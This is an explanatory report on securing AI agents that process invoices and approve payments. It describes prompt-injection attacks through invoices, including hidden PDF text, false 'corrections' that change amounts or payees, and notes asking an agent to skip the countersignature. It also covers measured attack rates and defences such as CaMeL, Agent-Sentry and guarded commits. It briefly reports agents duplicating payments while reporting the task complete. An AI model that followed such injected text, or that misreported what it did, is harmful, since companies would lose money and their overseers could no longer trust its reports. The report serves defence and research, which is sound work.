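
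Microsoft told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the user had written the emails, but it doesn't address what happens when the user forwards a summary of them. If user 2 had emailed the legal department about the discount and labelled the message confidential, the label should have kept the email out of Copilot's summaries. With the fault, Copilot could have included the discount in a summary for her, and she could have sent that summary to all eight people without realising where the figure came from.

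The fault needed no attacker, unlike EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability that Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft says it fixed EchoLeak before the vulnerability affected any customers.

Copilot can also reveal confidential files when it works as designed. Suppose somebody saved the contract in a folder that the whole company can open. Few people would have found it there, but an assistant that searches every folder can find it in seconds. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering", and recalls Copilot "wandering across SharePoint". Permission-aware retrieval doesn't help here, since user 3 is allowed to read the contract and would pass even a live check.

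An administrator can start to tell these problems apart by trying to open the source file as the user who got the answer. If the file doesn't open, the assistant's permission check has failed or its copy of the permissions is out of date. If the file opens and has a label that should have excluded it, the label control has failed, and the software maker may have to repair it. If the file opens and has no such label, the company probably shared it too widely and has to correct the access list. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting can hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot while the company corrects the list, but employees can still open the files themselves until the correction is finished.

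Unlabelled files are still a gap. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep such files out of the answers of Cowork, an agent in Copilot, if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that it will release the control in January 2027. For labelled files, a stricter setting now blocks every feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that analyses their content, according to WindowsForum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). Blocking is reasonable for files that no assistant needs to read. But an agent that checks the laptop invoice against the contract has to read the contract, so the company also needs to control who receives what the agent writes.

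## Can the text of a document change its own route or approval?

A conventional workflow engine routes the laptop invoice by comparing its total with a threshold, and only stores the rest of the text. If the supplier writes in the notes field that the company has already approved the payment, the engine stores the note and routes the invoice as usual. A dishonest supplier can inflate the total, but a false statement can change the route only if it is in a field that a rule uses.

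A language model reads the total, the notes and the small print as one text, and any of it can influence what the agent does next. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) traces the weakness to the context window, the text a model works from, which has no clear boundary between the company's instructions and the supplier's words. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the document that the model treats as an instruction.

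Web developers had a similar problem when people typed database commands into online forms. They fixed it by enclosing the input in boundaries that the database's parser always respects. But a language model has no fixed grammar, as Zhang, Baroian and colleagues point out in *Render Before Reading* (2026). Similar boundaries around an invoice therefore don't reliably stop the model from obeying instructions in it.

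### What a sender could gain

An outside sender could use the text of a document to get any of these:

- **A different route.** The agent might skip the countersignature because a note on the invoice claims that somebody has already approved the payment.
- **A false extracted value.** In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent pays the right person the wrong amount.
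- **A favourable recommendation.** *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites studies in which hidden instructions changed the scores and decisions that models produced when reviewing academic papers. Text in a PDF can be invisible on the page and still reach the model, so a person who opens the same file may notice nothing.
- **A changed payee.** In a case study from *AutoDojo* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text in the bill aims to redirect the payment to another account.

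Some false statements are ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the writer could have produced the same outcome by changing something under their own control. A biller decides what to bill, so an inflated amount on its own invoice is fraud. A job applicant may describe her own qualifications, but she has no authority to approve the hire, so a claim in her résumé that the personnel department has approved it is prompt injection.

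By this test, the laptop supplier may state what it thinks the company owes, but may not decide who approves the payment. Bank details are harder to classify because the real supplier may change banks, but an impostor using its name could send an invoice that looks identical. The company loses the same money whether it acts on a false value or a false instruction, so it needs protection against both.

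### How often do these attacks work?

Zhang and colleagues had seven security experts attack agents that carry out simulated banking tasks. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies in 144 hours, and 386 of them worked against at least one model. Each attack was tried on 42 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and the table shows the share of pairs in which at least one of the 386 strategies succeeded.

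| Model | Document supplied as text | Document supplied as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

These rates are worst cases, since one success among hundreds of attempts is enough to count. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran with a prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification, because under its usual prompt it often put off vague financial requests. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates describe only the older models.

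The experts repeatedly put the attacker's request at the bottom of a plausible invoice, with no elaborate story. For one combination of task and goal, the same short invoice worked against all four models as text and against three of them as a picture. It also achieved four different goals against Claude Opus 4.7, which had often resisted more elaborate claims of authority. These results all come from one user task, so they show that the disguise can fool a strong model, but not how often it would do so in an accounts department.

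Newer models resist crude attacks well. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions that pursue an unrelated goal with instructions that introduce a small error into an otherwise correct answer. In one banking example, the attacker keeps the recipient of a regular payment but raises the amount from 50 to 51. The table covers document tasks such as question answering and summarising. A case is a success if any of three attempts worked.

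| Model | Unrelated goal | Small error in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

The models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped. But the gap also appeared when they worked as agents. Across seven models, attacks that aimed for a wrong next step succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases on AgentDojo. A company that tests its invoice agent only with obviously unrelated instructions could therefore conclude that the agent is safe when it would still pay the wrong amount.

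### Making the text less persuasive

The easiest defences to add leave the agent unchanged and alter how it receives the document. Wang and colleagues tested several of these, along with more thorough designs, on simulated personal-assistant tasks. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and an attacking model had up to twelve rounds to improve each attack.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Task score without attacks |
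|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request around outside text | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a model to find and delete suspicious passages | 35.4% | 78.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks calls against the plan | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | Separates the planning model from the reading model | 0.0% | 33.7% |

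Marking the invoice as data halves the attack's success rate with little downside, but it doesn't show whether the data is true. An agent that pays invoices has to get the account number from somewhere. If the attacker presents a false number as a correction to an old record, the agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still use that number.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Pictionary, converts the untrusted text into an image before the model sees it. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from text, so they tend to treat words in an image as something to describe. In the results above, this helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot but the two stronger models only slightly.

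Models also sometimes misread long strings of digits in pictures, which is a problem for invoices. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7% of the numbers, addresses and links exactly, and its typical errors included miscounting zeros in account numbers. Pictionary doesn't protect against attacks in scanned invoices, which are already pictures. Its benefit may also shrink as developers train models to follow instructions in images. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to do this using harmless examples, attacks through pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

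### Planning before reading

A stronger approach limits what the document can influence, however persuasive it is. An agent that fixes its plan before reading the invoice won't add a step because the invoice contains a request for one. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving each step only the tools it needs. The agent would have no payment tool while reading the invoice, so even a successful injection could not make it pay anyone at that point.

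CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by using two models. The planning model sees the user's request but never the documents. It writes a short program, which for the laptop invoice might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice("laptops")
total   = ask_reader(invoice, "What is the total?")
account = ask_reader(invoice, "Which account should receive it?")
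request_countersignature(order)
create_payment(order, total, account)
```

The reading model answers the two questions but can't call any tools. If the invoice contains an instruction to skip the countersignature, only the reading model sees it, and that model can't remove the fourth line. But if the invoice lists a thief's account, the reading model can report it correctly and the program will pay the thief.

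CaMeL can also apply security rules that restrict what the program does with each value, but Wang and colleagues left those rules at their default, which allows every call. The zero in their table doesn't mean that the separation alone defeats false values. Many attacks never reached the reading model, partly because CaMeL took different steps from the agent the attackers had prepared them for.

DRIFT shows that a plan made in advance can't specify values that are still unknown. Before the agent reads anything, DRIFT lists the values it expects in each call. When a call needs an account that isn't known yet, DRIFT leaves that entry open. Its later check skips open entries, so it would not catch a wrong account.

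Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. The task score fell from 82.5% to 33.7%, and in a separate comparison, *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) found that CaMeL completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. Invoice processing might be affected less because its steps are more predictable than a personal assistant's, but neither comparison tested this.

### Checking where a value came from

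Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal's own system, examines the origin of each value in a proposed action. Suppose user 3 asks the agent to pay the laptop invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to an account that it found on the page. Agent-Sentry would handle the proposal in up to three stages:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of actions and the sources of the values with earlier runs. An account number from an outside document appears in both honest and malicious runs, so the classifier marks the payment as ambiguous.
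2. A fixed check looks for the account in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs and asks whether it came from a trusted source this time. A new account from an invoice fails, and the payment goes to the last stage.
3. A language model compares the payment with user 3's request and a short excerpt from the invoice. It blocks values that come from a passage containing commands or claims of authority, and allows values that come from the document's normal content.

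The last stage would probably catch a note telling the agent to use a different account, but it could miss a false account number in the usual place on the page. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge this and give the example of a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one except for the account number.

Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but that version was tested on the same runs used to build it. On runs it had not seen, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate work. The agent itself reports the source of each value. Agent-Sentry compares these reports with the source text, which reduces the risk of a false report but doesn't remove it.

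Agent-Sentry checks only actions, so it does not cover misleading summaries or recommendations. If hidden text in a PDF leads an agent to advise user 5 to approve a payment, there may be no suspicious action to block. A company can reduce this risk by comparing the text the software extracts with the text visible on the page, and by having the agent link each reason it gives to the record that supports it.

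### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose an invoice for $18,500 arrives in the laptop supplier's name, although the order was for $18,000. It lists an account ending in 9026, but the account in the supplier master file, the company's own record of its suppliers, ends in 4471. In a note, the sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and that finance has confirmed the change, and asks the agent to skip the countersignature and recommend immediate payment.

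| Defence | Skipped countersignature | Wrong account | Extra $500 | Favourable recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before reading | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Separate planning and reading models, without extra rules | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Limits the format, but the answer can be false |
| Agent-Sentry | Doesn't check for missing steps | May stop it, but can miss a realistic fake | Has no list of correct amounts | Outside its scope |
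| Comparison with the supplier file and the order | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | Gives the reviewer evidence against it |

Only the last defence tests whether the invoice is correct. Ordinary software can detect that 9026 differs from 4471 and that $18,500 is more than $18,000, then hold the payment without having to recognise an attack. It does this whether the cause is a thief, a typing error or a misread digit. The company still needs one of the other defences, or a fixed rule in the payment system, to keep the countersignature in place.

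A better design would leave the supplier's account out of the agent's request. The agent would supply the order number and the amount, and the payment service would look up the account in the master file. The account on the invoice would then be used only to detect a mismatch. The same principle applies to a policy gate that looks up an order's value instead of accepting the agent's figure.

An attacker would then try to change the master file, so the agent that reads invoices should not have permission to edit it. An employee should confirm any new account by calling a number the company already had, because the number on a false invoice may belong to the attacker. If the change is real, the call delays the payment by perhaps a day. A new supplier has no existing record to compare against, so a person has to verify its details before the first payment.

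Companies often let the comparison accept small differences for shipping or rounding. If this company allows 3%, an extra $500 on the laptop order passes. The payment service could flag a supplier whose invoices repeatedly come in just below that limit.

Asking the user to confirm each payment can also help. In a test from *GreyZone* (2026), an attacker tried to redirect a payment with a note on an invoice, and the banking assistant asked the user to confirm before submitting the payment. The run ended there, so no money moved. A real user might have confirmed, especially if the screen showed the new account without the one on file.

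### When a document should steer the work

Ignoring every instruction in a document would protect an agent from many attacks, but it would also make the agent fail at ordinary office work. In an example from *CoDeL* (2026), a genuine notice of a rent increase contains a request for the tenant to raise a standing order to €1,350. The attacker leaves that request intact and adds a false correction to one date, which seems to justify a separate transfer of €50. The agent should update the standing order and refuse the transfer, although both requests appear in the same document and sound equally reasonable.

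*AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the material they must read contains at least one helpful instruction. According to Sequeira and Iqbal, CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can solve the problem. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent will sometimes accept a false approval if it trusts such statements and reject a real one if it ignores them. Filters that examine only the email can't tell whether the approval is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two such filters on pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed authority. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

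Their argument applies to an agent that has no way to check the claim. In an approval workflow, the system can check its own records for the department head's decision. The email can tell the agent which approval to look for, but only the record counts as approval. If the department head approved the refund by phone, she has the minor inconvenience of entering her approval before the refund can proceed.

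The rule suggested earlier for the agent's own changes can also apply to requests in a document. The agent may act on a request alone only if doing so makes the route stricter. If a supplier writes that an invoice may be a duplicate, for example, the agent can put the invoice on hold. Attackers could abuse this to delay a competitor's payment, but a person can release the hold.

Following a genuine request can also mean relaxing the route's checks. Suppose the laptop supplier's quotation requires a 30% deposit before delivery. The usual workflow pays only after two people have signed for the goods, so the agent can't simply follow the quotation. It can draft a route that includes the $5,400 deposit and send the draft to an employee who is allowed to approve advance payments.

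## What makes an approval binding on what the agent then does?

Sending a payment to the right approver achieves little if the approver's decision doesn't control what happens next. In a conventional workflow, user 5 approves the laptop payment and a fixed program sends the money. With an agent, user 5 clicks "approve", but the agent holds the bank credential and decides what to send. Unless software ties the payment to the approval, the agent can pay without approval, pay a different amount, or never pay. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in programming. The person who approved a change to shared code typically also held the login used to merge it, but now an agent may hold that login while the person reads the change elsewhere.

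*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines two duties of an approval system. After a refusal, the refused effect must never happen, even if it would later be reversed. After an approval, every action that is still authorised and possible, and whose conditions still hold, must finish within a set number of turns. If A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises and D is the set already done, the agent still has to complete A \ D, the actions in A that aren't in D.

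Both duties can apply to one request, for example if user 2 approves the laptops but refuses the docking stations. A test has to cover both, because a useless program can fulfil either one alone. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a program that blocked every request prevented all 100 refused actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones, while a program that carried out every request did the opposite.

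### Do models finish what people approve?

Deng and colleagues used tasks from a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing its delivery address. They stopped each of 100 tasks at the moment of decision and ran it twice from the same state, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They then checked the shop's records instead of relying on the agent's own report.

| Model | Approved tasks finished | Refused actions carried out |
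|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All three | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

In one of the seven unfinished tasks, a user approved two cancellations, and the agent cancelled one order and asked again about the other. In another, the agent confused the customer's profile address with the address on the order. At least one delay was reasonable, because the agent had found a price difference on an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it.

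The refusals held in all 100 runs for each model, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. In 3,300 further approval runs with several versions of the prompt, 68 (2.1%) stayed unfinished. Restating each approved action by name raised GPT-6.1-Sol's result from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks. It had no clear benefit for Claude Haiku 5.5, where so few tasks improved that the gain could be due to chance.

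An accounts department can easily miss an unfinished approval. The screen shows the laptop payment as approved, so nobody looks at it again until the supplier complains.

### Approvals that get lost or go out of date

In separate tests, Deng and colleagues kept the agent's requests fixed and varied the framework, the software that runs the agent. CrewAI 1.15.37 did not carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it blocked all 672 refused ones. The failure occurred when a workflow paused for approval at a point where parallel branches join, or at a step that chooses between branches. On resuming, CrewAI still had the approval and the business data, but it had lost the record that it had to return to the approved branch. A repaired copy carried out all 672 approved actions. The tests repeated 42 requests under many conditions, so the 50% failure rate probably reflects the share of those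 conditions that triggered the fault.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals in a different way. Three tasks each required two cancellations, and the user approved both. ADK carried out both when the approvals came back in separate replies, but only one when they came back in a single reply. This happened in all three tasks with all three models. If user 5 selected two payments and clicked "approve all", a system with this fault could pay one supplier but not the other.

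The opposite problem appeared in Agno, another framework. A user approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained, and another authorised payment then reduced the balance before the agent resumed. Agno made the transfer anyway. In another test, the user sent a message withdrawing one transfer and approving a different one, but Agno made the withdrawn transfer before the agent processed the message. Agno stored the pending confirmation separately from the conversation, so the user's message did not cancel it. Both results occurred in all four runs of each test with each model.

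A pause for approval may also fail to stop the agent's other actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, other actions in the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, an agent might ask user 2 to approve the laptop order and, in the same step, email the supplier that the order is on its way. The email would go out even if user 2 then refused the order.

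Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, one of these frameworks. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 694 due later did. A designer can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by giving the approval its own step. Models may rarely cause the problem in everyday work, since they made changes one at a time in more natural customer-service tasks.

### Workflows that act after "Reject"

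An approval step can fail because the workflow's designer never used the answer, even when the model and the framework work correctly. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a program that links services, like Power Automate. They selected 100 workflows with approval paths they could interpret, of which 59 allowed a fair comparison between approval and refusal. Four of those 59 carried out the protected action after a refusal.

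Three of the four waited for a decision and then continued regardless of what the decision was. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth entered its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Replacing that word with "Pending" fixed the error.

All four workflows would pass a check that only confirms an approval step exists. The company should run each workflow twice with test data, once approving the request and once rejecting it, and look at what happened in the purchasing system or the bank.

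The four failures are 6.8% of the 59, but Deng and colleagues chose workflows they could interpret and shop tasks likely to cause trouble. Their study explains how approvals stop controlling the work, but not how often this happens in companies. Framework makers may also have fixed some of the faults in later versions.

### What exactly did the person approve?

An approval can reach the agent intact and still not cover what the agent does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, all for faults that the makers have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command that the approval screen had partly hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one, a user approved running a script, and the product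 then ran a rewritten version.

Similar faults could occur in purchasing. A payment screen might show the supplier's name but not the account number, or somebody might replace the approved quotation with another file of the same name. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the content changes. The system stores the hash of what the reviewer saw and compares it with the hash of what the agent is about to do. *Agenra* (2026) applies a strict form of this, in which each approval covers one operation with exact inputs and works once, and even identical text from a new source needs a fresh approval.

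Santos-Grueiro requires the software to find a single approval that meets every condition, because checking each condition separately can let an unapproved action through. Suppose user 2 approves an $18,000 laptop order, and the supplier then raises the price to $19,500. User 3 approves the new version but withdraws the approval an hour later. If a program checks whether any approval is in force, it finds user 2's. If it then checks whether anyone has approved the current version, it finds user 3's. Both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves an order for $19,500.

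User 5 could also withdraw her approval between the last check and the payment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between time of check and time of use, a weakness programmers already knew from other software. A payment service can close the gap by checking the approval and making the payment in one indivisible step, but only if it also stores the approvals.

If a separate service stores the approvals, Santos-Grueiro's design has that service issue a reservation for one exact payment. The reservation can be used only once and soon expires. The payment service uses it up in the same step that records the payment. In a test with simulated ticket changes, checking the document's version missed every withdrawn approval because the document hadn't changed. Asking the approval service again caught approvals withdrawn before it answered but missed those withdrawn just after. The reservation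 method blocked payment in both cases.

A model can't replace this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through, and instructed them in the prompt to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many of 36 tasks each of three models completed without valid authority.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
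|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |

Notices help a lot, but only if they reach the model in time for it to react. LangChain, a popular framework, carries out an approved action when it resumes, without checking again, so the model has no turn in which to react. In 23 runs where something changed before the approval arrived, LangChain made all 28 pending changes without valid authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the software refused all 28.

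### Which changes should cancel an approval?

Under the strictest rule, any change voids the approval. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), this includes a change to the target, value, document revision or task state. The rule is safe and easy to program, but it can stop the laptop payment because somebody corrected a delivery note. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each model had at least three actions refused because of a change to a field it had not read.

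In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compare a version check with a check of the facts that determine whether the action is safe. For the laptop payment, these facts might be the supplier, the account, the amount and the two signatures on the goods received note. Under the second check, a new account number would cancel the approval but a new delivery note would not. The weakness is that somebody has to list these facts, and if they forget the currency, an approval for 18,000 dollars could become a payment of 18,000 pounds.

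The strict version seems better for payments, because a second look takes user 5 a minute and a wrong payment may be hard to recover. For a contract that several people edit for weeks, the strict version would require so many repeat approvals that a list of essential facts might be safer in practice.

### Guarded commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these protections in a design they call a guarded commit. An append-only ledger stores each approval with the exact content and evidence that the reviewer saw. Only a small program called the commit adapter holds the credential for the final action, so the agent can make a payment only by asking the adapter. A third component, the transaction manager, fixes which version of the company's rules applies to the run.

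The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

1. **Every path has its approval.** Before the run, a validator checks that every route to the payment passes through the right kind of approval. The adapter then checks the route the run actually took. An approval from the branch for small orders doesn't count if the laptop order took the branch for large ones. The language model never supplies the record of the route.
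2. **The rules have not shifted.** The reviewer must have decided under the rule version, and the state of the ledger, that the transaction manager fixed at the start.
3. **The content is identical.** The payment must match the hash in the approval.
4. **Any reuse is safe.** If the decision comes from an earlier identical case, the earlier reviewer's authority must still be sufficient. The system also has to write a new approval record instead of pointing to the old one. If an automatic rule made the decision, the checks that belong to that rule must have passed.

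The laptop payment could pass through the system like this:

1. At 10:00 the agent prepares a payment of $18,000. The transaction manager fixes version 12 of the payment rules.
2. User 5 sees the order, the invoice and both signatures. She notices a $200 delivery charge that the supplier had agreed to waive, reduces the amount to $17,800 and approves it. The ledger stores three hashes, for the original payment, her edit and the result.
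3. At 10:20 user 4 corrects a typing error in the payment reference. The content no longer matches the approved hash, so the adapter refuses to pay. User 5 looks at the corrected version and approves it.
4. The agent asks the adapter to pay. All four conditions hold, and the adapter calls the bank, but the connection drops before the bank answers.
5. The adapter sends the request again with the same idempotency key, an identifier that it derives from the approval record. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying again.

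Fixing the rule version makes it possible to reconstruct the decision later, but it can also let an action go ahead under outdated rules. If finance tightens the payment rules at 10:10, a literal reading of the scheme still lets the laptop payment through under version 12. Santos-Grueiro's 17 faults include a similar case, in which a product ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy. A company that uses guarded commits should therefore be able to cancel open runs when it closes a loophole. *Faramesh* (2026) instead describes a system in which a person's approval only updates the recorded state, and the software evaluates the action again before releasing it.

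The adapter protects the payment only if no other route to the bank exists. Many coding agents can access the user's credentials when they run commands, so they could bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave approvals by several people for later work. The design can handle each approval in the purchase order separately because each has one reviewer, but the workflow engine still has to enforce the rule that different people create and approve the payment. The adapter also cannot determine whether user 5 made a good decision.

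### What past decisions can test

To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues converted 271,035 public records of human decisions into ledger entries. The records cover agent-written code changes on GitHub, Wikipedia translations and writing suggestions. Replaying the 252,386 records that included the final content reproduced the stored hash every time. This shows that the ledger can preserve content accurately, but the result is modest because unchanged data should always give the same hash.

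They also estimated how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing earlier decisions on identical cases, and how many more it could have skipped with simple rules. One rule passed code changes that affected only documentation, and another passed short, low-risk translations. A "different outcome" means the system's decision differed from what the person had done.

| Records | Skipped by reuse | Different outcome | Skipped by reuse and rules | Different outcome |
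|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| 236,532 translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| 1,447 writing records | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

All percentages are shares of the whole collection. The translation rule did especially badly. Of the extra translations it passed, people had handled about 63% differently, usually by editing them. A different outcome isn't necessarily an error, since two translators may prefer different words. But the ledger showed which rule caused the increase, and a company would need to know this before applying such a rule to invoices.

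Reusing approvals for invoices would be difficult even without such rules. A monthly software invoice has a new number and date each time, so a system that requires an exact match sends it back to a person. If the system ignores those fields, it may treat an accidental duplicate of last month's invoice as already approved.

None of the public records includes proof of the reviewer's authority, so the replay could not test that part of the fourth condition with real data. The validator that checks for missing approvals made no mistakes on 999 test plans, but Bindschaedler and colleagues generated the plans and inserted the faults themselves. They did not compare the design with an existing approval system or try to bypass the adapter. The evidence suggests that companies could build such a ledger, but it does not yet suggest that the ledger would prevent more bad payments than their current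 software.

### One approval, two payments

To make an approval single-use, the software has to count how many times the approved action happens, not just how many times each token is used. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The system issues a token that works once, and the transfer succeeds, but the message reporting its success is lost before it reaches the agent. The agent asks again, receives a new token and repeats the transfer, so the user pays $1,000 even though the agent used each token only once.

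Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 10,152 cases in which the result of an action was uncertain, and the agents repeated the request in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation was lost and 24.0% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of the token. Its database allows only one record for each combination of an action and a confirmation by the user, however often the agent asks. The record normally permits one use, which passes through three states:

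- **Issued.** The approval is ready to use. The user can still withdraw it, and it has an expiry time.
- **Prepared.** One worker has claimed it and is about to call the bank. If two workers try at once, only one succeeds.
- **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt with the matching key.

After a crash, the system finds the record in the prepared state and repeats the call with the same key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program, no action happened twice, provided the receiving service honoured the key. An ordinary server database with the same records and steps worked equally well, so a company doesn't need a new kind of token. If the company wants to pay for two identical orders, user 5 has to confirm twice or approve two uses.

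The record of an approval has to stay outside the agent's transcript. Shah and Kathrotia point out that recovery software may shorten or replay the transcript, which could make a used approval look unused. Some frameworks also repeat actions without any decision by the model. Khan found that LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, so a step that emails a supplier and then waits for approval sends the email twice.

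A short expiry time leaves less time for circumstances to change after an approval. But if the laptop approval expires after five minutes and the bank's system is down for an hour, user 5 has to approve again. Approving again is safe only if the first request never reached the bank.

### Has the money already gone?

An agent could check the bank statement before it retries a payment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of check with nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both arrived.

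More careful checking can't solve this. The first payment request may have vanished, or it may arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, the agent sees exactly the same things in both cases. Li assumes that the agent always completes the payment within time T if the first request has vanished, and that new payments take time λ to appear on the statement. Li proves that if δ > T + λ, the agent will also send a second request when the first is only delayed, and the company will pay twice.

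Waiting longer helps if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. Li found that without such a guarantee, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs when delays ranged up to two hours. Idempotency keys worked much better, reducing duplicates from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key out of the first attempt or changed it in the second. The surrounding software should therefore attach the key, as the commit adapter does. Before giving an agent any part in payments, a company should ask whether its bank accepts such keys.

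In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. An accounts department that relied on these reports would find the second payment only when it compared its records with the bank's.

A fresh approval can lead to a duplicate payment despite the key. If the laptop request gets no answer and user 5 approves the payment again, the adapter derives a new key from the new approval record, and the bank treats the request as a new payment. *Guarded Commits* lists fresh review as one of the options when the ledger has no record of a completed action, so the reviewer must first find out what happened to the old request. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) builds this check into the software. It keeps the original reservation while the outcome is uncertain, and allows one replacement only after proof that the first request had no effect and can no longer have one.

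### When permission changes before a retry

User 5 might also lose her authority before the bank's answer arrives. Whether the agent may check that the first payment went through is then a separate question from whether it may send a second one. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested four ways to restart a refund after such an interruption. They ran 42 sequences of events for each method on both LangGraph and Temporal, and the two systems gave identical results.

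| Method after a restart | Sequences handled correctly | Verified completions | Outcome left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again under the old permission with a new key | 30 of 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Check the current permission, then send with a new key | 36 of 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Look up the first request and never send again | 42 of 42 | 21 | 6 |

Checking permission prevented refunds that nobody could authorise any more, but six sequences with valid permission still produced two refunds. Reusing the same key failed where the service didn't support keys or no longer stored them. It also let the system send requests after the user had lost permission.

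Looking up the first request avoided both problems because it needs only read permission. The tests used no language model, and Marla and Bhatnagar wrote all four methods. They also required current permission for every repeat, though some systems deliberately don't. So the perfect score applies only to these sequences and rules.

In the six open cases, the system could not establish what had happened, so it kept the refund reserved to prevent a second attempt. For the laptop payment, somebody in finance would have to call the bank. If no money has left and the bank confirms that it has cancelled the request, an employee who currently has the authority can approve a new payment.

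## Does a second approval still protect when reviewers are overloaded or are themselves agents?

Suppose the company adds a seventh step for payments above $10,000, so that users 5 and 6 must both approve the laptop payment. The extra step takes user 6's time and delays the payment. It is worthwhile only if user 6 notices errors that user 5 missed and would not readily help user 5 commit fraud. The workflow engine can check that two different accounts approved the payment, but it can't check either assumption.

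### How often do people catch a bad request?

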